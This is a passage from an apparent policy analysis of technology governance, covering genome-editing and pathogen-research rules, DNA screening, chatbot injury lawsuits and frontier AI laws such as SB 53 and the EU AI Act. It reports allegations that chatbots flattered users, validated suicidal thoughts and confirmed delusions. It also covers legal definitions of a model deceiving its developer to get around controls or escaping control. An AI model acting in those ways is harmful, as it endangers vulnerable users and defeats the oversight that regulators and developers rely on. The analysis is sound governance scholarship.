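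The EU then put much the same idea into law when the European Parliament approved *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) on 17 June 2026. Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, in *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), describes two categories. The first covers plants whose genetic changes could have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law treats them much like ordinary crops. The second covers other edited plants, and national governments may ban their cultivation, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

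Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of engineered crops, argues that the law in effect deregulates the vast majority of new engineered plants. The law will apply from 2028, five years after the Commission proposed it and ten years after the court ruling that prompted it. This delay shows that even a law written for a specific technology can lag behind it, which is known as the pacing problem. The American department acted in two years, but its rule lasted only four because the department had stretched an old statute and failed to convince a court.

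The American agencies mostly pass the four tests for products. Their authority has gaps, as with the lawn grass, but these have caused no known harm. Their knowledge has been weaker. In 2005 USDA's own inspector general found that the department did not always know where companies were running field trials. The agencies usually act before a product reaches the market, and a company that wants to sell one has strong reasons to obey. The European system has fuller authority, demands more information, and also acts before release. Its weakness, which the four tests do not measure, is that people lose benefits when an institution contains a risk by approving almost nothing.

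### American rules on dangerous pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, but a small part could make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. Supporters argue that this work helps scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics reply that a single accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

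The dispute became public in 2011, after two teams with NIH funding had modified a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. The government issued its first policy on such research the next year. In 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of government staff to live anthrax. That October, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and two kinds of coronavirus.

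In 2017, a review process replaced the pause. Funding agencies such as NIH had to identify proposed research that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen and send it to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Reason also reports that NIH funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology throughout this period, and that the panel never reviewed that work. NIH has maintained that it did not meet the definition of research requiring review.

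That disagreement points to a flaw in the review process, whoever is right about Wuhan. The panel could examine only the projects the funding agency chose to send it, and the agency had already judged their science worth funding. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. If the panel reviewed only a few projects, outsiders could not tell whether few were dangerous or the agencies had referred too few.

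In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the policy vastly expanded the number of pathogens and experiments needing review and put a heavy burden on universities, but universities prepared for it anyway. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump ordered his staff to revise or replace it within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting proposals for dangerous gain-of-function research.

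On 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy and three earlier ones. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, if the result could seriously damage society. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions.

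Other projects might produce one of these outcomes, and experts would give that more than a trivial chance. These can still receive money, but only after a new process:

- The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project might qualify.
- A committee at the scientist's institution weighs the risks and benefits and prepares a plan to keep the project from becoming dangerous.
- A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
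- The funding agency decides.

This partly corrects the flaw of 2017, because one body now reviews projects for every agency. It can also randomly audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say that their work is not dangerous. If an audit finds a false declaration, the scientist and the institution can lose their federal funding for up to five years. But the scientist applying for the grant still makes the first judgement, and the agency that would fund the work still makes the final one.

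Scientists disagree about whether the new US policy bans the right things. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks its vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict, according to *Why the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), experts warn that the restrictions could leave the country less ready for an outbreak.

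The suspended projects partly support these complaints. Huxiu reports that the government halted 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The suspensions continue until agencies issue their own detailed rules. The policy gives agencies 120 days to do so in one passage and 180 days in another, so the rules are due in either November 2026 or January 2027.

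Universities have had to adjust to each of these changes, none of which came from Congress. A president can replace an executive policy quickly, which helps when knowledge changes. But a university cannot easily train staff and build committees for rules that may be withdrawn the day before they take effect.

### Laboratories without federal money

The United States has no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. The program applies to private laboratories too, but it doesn't cover pathogens that nobody has thought to list.

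Trump's order of May 2025 also called for a strategy to govern research without federal funding. Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* gives the deadline as 180 days, which passed in November 2025. The July 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new statute. In the meantime, universities with federal money must report any privately funded work of this kind once a year. The policy encourages but does not require laboratories without federal money to adopt similar safeguards, and it warns that refusal could count against them if they later apply for funding.

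NIH is also rewriting its Guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them from recombinant DNA to all biological hazards. They would apply to any institution that receives NIH money, including its projects that NIH does not fund. But compliance would remain a condition of an NIH award, as it has been since 1976, and NIH asked the public how it might encourage everyone else to comply voluntarily.

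Nobody knows how many laboratories are in this position. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone found them by accident. In December 2022, a local building inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory storing infectious material. An existing institution did find it, but only because the inspector happened to be checking for building code violations.

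### DNA suppliers that do not screen

Laboratories can order specific DNA sequences from companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is before filling the order. This screening is one of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a private initiative. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies developed screening software over the following years, and the larger ones formed a consortium with common standards. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He wants the government to regulate the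 industry because screening costs money and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the order.

In 2024 the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding. Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework, but they missed the deadline by 15 months. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, examines it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded scientists must buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers laboratory machines that make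 DNA, which must not run any job the software has not authorised.

NTI considers this a workable system with real penalties, but it has the same limit as the NIH Guidelines. A supplier that sells only to private customers is not required to screen and has little reason to accept the cost. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone but are not required to.

| Who | Duties in pathogen research | Duties over synthetic DNA |
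|---|---|---|
| University with federal life-science funding | Follow the July 2026 policy and report privately funded projects | Buy only from certified suppliers |
| Private laboratory without federal funding | Follow the Select Agent rules if it holds a listed pathogen | None |
| Certified DNA supplier | Not applicable | Screen, check customers, report and keep records |
| Supplier with only private customers | Not applicable | None |

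Support for closing this gap is unusually broad. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for mandatory screening. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills, and California has its own bill. The federal bills are a good test of whether Congress can create dedicated governance when the industry itself asks for it. Congress had not done so by mid-November 2026, when NTI published its analysis.

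Even a federal law would have limits, because a determined buyer could order DNA from abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, arguing that if the United States required screening from everyone who sells there, foreign suppliers would have a financial reason to comply even without a treaty. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are working on similar rules. But a supplier could still give up the American market and sell elsewhere.

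Gammack also points out that most screening software looks for a resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, and AI can help design sequences that do the same harm with less resemblance. A law that required today's method would become outdated. NTI wants Congress to have the rules reviewed every two years, with federal testers trying to defeat the software.

Oversight of dangerous research does much worse than oversight of products on the four tests. The government has authority over researchers with federal funding and people who hold a listed pathogen, but not over most others. It relies largely on scientists to report their own work. It can act before an experiment begins, which is the right time, but only if it knows about the experiment. Losing five years of grants would be a serious penalty for any university, but the threat doesn't deter private laboratories that have no grants.

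Liability cannot make up for gaps in the oversight of pathogen research. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid would cost the world economy more than $12 trillion by 2024, which gives an idea of what a pandemic can cost, wherever that virus came from. Harvard, the richest university in the world, has an endowment of less than half of 1% of that amount, so it could pay for only a tiny fraction of the damage.

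Proof would also be difficult. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox after working one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The British authorities prosecuted the university under the workplace safety act, but the court acquitted it because prosecutors could not prove how the virus had reached her. That case involved one victim and one obvious source, and proof would be harder after a pandemic with millions of victims and perhaps no agreement on where it began.

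Existing institutions could fix some of these failures. Britain's 1978 regulations covered private laboratories under a general safety law, and Congress could give an existing American agency similar powers. The case for a separate body is strongest for reviewing the most dangerous projects, because the agencies that fund research have an interest in approving it.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and every known organism uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. It might also have few natural predators and could spread uncontrollably. The scientists, some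 of whom had previously hoped to build mirror cells themselves, asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

No agency had the job of preventing the creation of mirror bacteria. The Select Agent list covers existing pathogens, and the Coordinated Framework was written for commercial products. Scientists had to act first, as they did in 1974, but this time they acted much earlier. Berg and his colleagues paused experiments that laboratories could already carry out, while "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. That gives governments time to write rules before companies or careers depend on the work.

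It also makes the danger harder to establish. Researchers can study mirror molecules separately, but they cannot safely release a whole mirror bacterium to see how it would behave. Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

The US government responded within 20 months. A footnote in its July 2026 policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, so federal agencies may not fund it. According to Huxiu, no government has yet passed a law against it. Privately funded laboratories and many laboratories abroad therefore have only the scientists' request to consider. The 1974 pause had to last seven months before Asilomar produced something to replace it, but this one may have to last for decades, while the tools become cheaper and more laboratories learn to use them.

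## Chatbot injury suits

The farmers who sued Bayer over contaminated rice could price their losses and name the company responsible. Since 2024, families have sued in American courts over a less familiar injury. They say that chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, encouraged their relatives to kill themselves or fed delusions that ended in violence. When the first family sued, no American legislature had written a law for companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character. The lawyers relied on the much older law of negligence and product liability.

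### What a claimant must prove

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this failure caused the injury, and that the law recognises the injury as harm.

Product liability suits mostly avoid the question of whether the company took enough care. The claimant has to show that the company sold a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the death of a 16-year-old, uses the first test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for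 Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

The type of injury can also defeat a claim. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addiction to online gambling because state law required a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. A death meets that requirement, but a chatbot user's months of delusion may not.

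Causation is usually harder to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between someone else's wrongdoing and the death, with some exceptions. A crime by a third person can also break the chain.

A company can also argue that its chatbot is not a product. If a court calls it a service, the family has to prove carelessness. If the court treats the chatbot's messages as speech that the First Amendment protects, the family may lose even if the company was careless. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guidebook. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but accepted that aviation charts can be one because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A chatbot resembles both the book and the charts in some ways.

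Technology companies can also invoke Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. This defence is less useful to a company whose chatbot writes its own messages, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls it highly unlikely to succeed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented or famous characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the company had failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship between her son and a chatbot, and that the app had not responded adequately when he mentioned self-harm (Duffy, 2026,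 *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and its messages were protected speech. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway did not rule on what had caused the boy's death.

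Lawyers disagree about what Conway decided. National Law Review reads the ruling as holding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's article says that the question remained open. Her reasoning allows both readings. According to Moody's, she accepted product claims about the app's features, such as its lack of an age check, and distinguished those features from the ideas in its messages. She also declined to rule so early in the case that the chatbot's messages were speech under the First Amendment.

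Separating design from content works fairly well for a missing age check but is harder for what a chatbot tells a suicidal child. Hilbert (2026) points out in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that in such cases the speech is itself the harm, and that the law has no clear basis for distinguishing it from the product.

The parties agreed to settle this case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas in January 2026, so no higher court had to resolve the issue. They did not disclose the terms. Conway's ruling can influence other judges but does not bind them.

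Character.AI had already changed its app by then. It announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. This is good evidence that liability can affect a developer's behaviour, but the company was also under other pressure. Garcia had testified before Congress in September 2025, and federal and state authorities were taking an interest that month.

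### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that the chatbot had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that any cause lay at least partly in his misuse of ChatGPT.

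By November 2025, lawyers wanted one court to handle eight such cases together. They argued that the cases involved the same design defects, such as a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined twelve cases on 3 February. OpenAI had supported the request and Adam Raine's father had opposed it. The order paused every case until a trial judge took over. Coordination avoids repeated work and contradictory rulings, but it can delay the cases of families who sued first.

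| Step | *Garcia* | *Raine* |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Suit filed | October 2024, about 8 months later | August 2025, over 4 months later |
| Early ruling | May 2025, about 15 months after the death | February 2026 (coordination only), about 10 months after the death |
| Position at the end | Settlement in January 2026, about 22 months after the death | Unresolved in December 2026, about 20 months after the death |

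Thirty-three coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman on 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) describes a similar suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl.

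Other suits concern violence against third parties. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the second suit duplicated the first, but in April 2026 a federal judge let both continue. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused the mother's death may be a different question from whether it caused the son's suicide.

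The largest group of claims came from a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, without telling the police. The claimants allege that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. In November it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

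One claimant relies on a 1976 ruling by California's highest court that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that the conversations are protected speech, and that ChatGPT is an online service rather than a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also makes the product argument in Florida, where it wants a court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 university shooting.

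Suits over social media suggest how long these questions could take to settle. In a case that began in 2023, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and on 9 June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge based liability on the design of the apps, not on what other users had posted. Meta expects to win on appeal. Three years after the case began, it was still unresolved, and the apps had been popular with teenagers for more than a decade.

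### Agencies and attorneys general

In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on discrimination and bias in automated systems. They said their existing powers covered these systems just as they covered other practices. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The statement gave the agencies no new powers, and it mainly concerned lending, hiring and housing. But an employer could no longer plausibly claim that the law did not apply to a decision because software had made it.

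On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' attention. The 1914 act that created the FTC lets it demand such reports without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. The process can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice.

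State attorneys general have been more aggressive. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Pennsylvania followed in May. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued because one of the app's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. States already police false claims to be a doctor, so Pennsylvania's complaint did not depend on whether software is a product.

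On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for telling parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, note that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. Consumer law helps here because a state can usually prove deception without showing that a particular conversation caused a particular death, though it helps less against a company that makes no promises about safety.

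### Companion chatbot statutes

Lawsuits also led to legislation. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) credits them with prompting California politicians to pass new chatbot bills. The best known, SB 243, became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and it requires their operators to:

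- tell users that they are talking to a machine, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- report each year, from July 2027, on their crisis referrals and their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

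Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in early 2026 that are due to take effect in January 2027.

On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill. It would have stopped companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom feared it would in practice ban children from using these products altogether.

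SB 243 is dedicated governance, because it applies to one kind of software. But it created no new agency and relies on ordinary courts for most of its enforcement. It also came after Conway had let Garcia's claims proceed, so the courts were already responding when the legislature acted. The law added duties that apply before anyone is hurt, which a damages suit can encourage but not directly impose. These statutes therefore support the second of the three answers, that existing institutions suffice once adapted, and would be weak evidence for creating a new AI regulator.

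### From single deaths to catastrophe

Courts' authority to hear these cases has not been much of a problem. Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon, could sue in San Francisco over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. OpenAI wants a court in British Columbia to try the Tumbler Ridge cases, and if it succeeds, the claimants could still pursue their claims there.

Lawsuits can also uncover information a company would rather keep private. The Tumbler Ridge claimants are arguing over more than 4,000 pages of the killer's chat history. OpenAI wants all of it to stay sealed, saying disclosure could harm a police investigation, while the province and the school district would black out only the sensitive parts. A settlement usually ends this process, as it did in *Garcia*. Hilbert thinks existing law is enough for most AI harms, but he lists the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model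 as one of four remaining gaps.

The effect on incentives is harder to judge. In Shavell's model, a company takes too little care if few victims sue. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates would be 630,000 people among 900 million users. Many would have been ill anyway, so this is not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT harmed even a small fraction of them, most of those it harmed have not sued.

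Some companies also cannot pay much. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The app's buyer and Disney, which wanted a technology licence, offered a combined $44.7 million in cash, subject to a judge's approval. Families with unsettled claims may have to share what is left with other creditors, so the judgment-proof problem can arise even when damages are far below catastrophic scale.

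The suits' weakest point is timing, because all of the private claims followed an alleged injury and most of the major legal questions remained open in December 2026. The delay is partly tolerable because the companies could change their chatbots after the first deaths, which may make later users safer, though nothing repairs the loss to the first families. Lawyers and judges also learn more about what went wrong with each new suit. An irreversible catastrophe might leave no later users to protect and no second case to learn from.

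The cases also concern products that people were already using. A court can sometimes order a company to stop before it does harm, but someone generally has to show that an injury is imminent. That would be difficult with a model that a company is still testing and has told nobody about. The attorneys general can more easily act early, because they can sue over a misleading safety claim before anyone has been hurt by the danger it concealed. But they need a public claim to challenge and enough information from inside the company to show that it is false.

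## Laws written for frontier AI

California, New York and the European Union have each enacted a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These laws are more ambitious than California's SB 243, which sets rules for one kind of product, and they cover some of what a company does before it sells anything. They mostly require a developer to plan for severe risks, act on the plan and report serious incidents. None requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a model, whereas a power company needs one before it runs a nuclear reactor.

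### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was stricter. SB 1047, which both houses of the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
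- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

After a serious violation, the state's attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He then set up a working group. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of the bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would design and disclose their own safeguards and others would check them.

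SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. It drops the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the audits, and it sets a 15-day deadline for most incident reports. A draft from mid-2025 would still have required outside audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose to give the new auditing industry time to grow. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies.

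### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later improvements, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so the law covers a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to build a model and 2 × 10^25 to refine it. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with a frontier model must still report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

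The law defines catastrophic risk with numbers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
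- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack in which a human hacker closely directs the model would therefore not qualify under the second item, however much damage it did. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

A threshold of $1 billion in damage is far below harm from which society could not recover. Several AI developers could pay for that much damage, and courts could handle the claims. The low threshold is still sensible for a reporting law, because officials would learn nothing from a rule that applied only to unrecoverable harm.

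Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework's contents, so a company could raise the level of danger at which it adds safeguards and still comply if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

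When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The confidential summary partly fills the gap that Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in September 2026. It gives a public authority some information about models that nobody outside the company can use, though that information comes from the company's own assessment.

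Incident reports go to the same office. A company has 15 days to report after it discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
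- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it did not fit any of the first three.

Staff whose job is to assess or manage these incidents may report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Employees in other roles have only the weaker protection of California's general whistleblower law.

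Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the penalty covers. The law created no new agency, so administering it falls to the state's emergency services office, which mostly prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, and to the attorney general, who has many other duties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the most damaging criticism of this design, which is that the state has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply. It has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law, arguing that disclosure leaves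 companies free to experiment and lets the state base later rules on demonstrated risks. But demonstrating a risk takes reliable evidence, and under SB 53 almost all the evidence comes from the companies.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other states copied California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it the following spring to bring it close to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

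The European Union's AI Act is much broader, with rules for systems as different as recruitment software and police cameras. Lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
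|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for most duties | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for most duties | 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
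| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

The California and EU laws differ most in their fines. A company with $20 billion in revenue risks $1 million per violation in California and up to $600 million in the EU. The European Commission can also demand documents, examine a model directly and order a company to withdraw it from the market. On paper, the Commission passes the knowledge and incentive tests far more easily than California does, but it has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it uses them.

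The Commission may also have the wrong kind of law for the newest products. It proposed the Act in 2021, before AI agents were in common use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company releases it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role.

In an experiment, Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who asked and offered to deliver goods in person. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. No single output was dangerous or unlawful, but many small decisions added up to a failure that testing the model before release might not have revealed.

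Gardhouse and colleagues found that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act but do not necessarily fall into its high-risk category, which carries most of the duties. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, and an agent can make it unclear which of them should act. The duties for models with systemic risk fit agents better, because the voluntary code of practice explaining those duties includes extensive precautions for developers to take against misuse. These findings come from legal analysis of the text and the institutions rather than from failed cases. If they are right, the EU's dedicated AI law, despite its real sanctions, still has the pacing problem, in which law lags behind technology.

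### California's second round

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the public has seen little of what the state has learned. The companies' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services has until 2027 to begin publishing anonymised summaries.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it produces information that later laws can draw on. The law's value therefore depends on choices officials are still making, such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. The study calls the law a critical first step but finds that California needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop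 their own successors with little human involvement.

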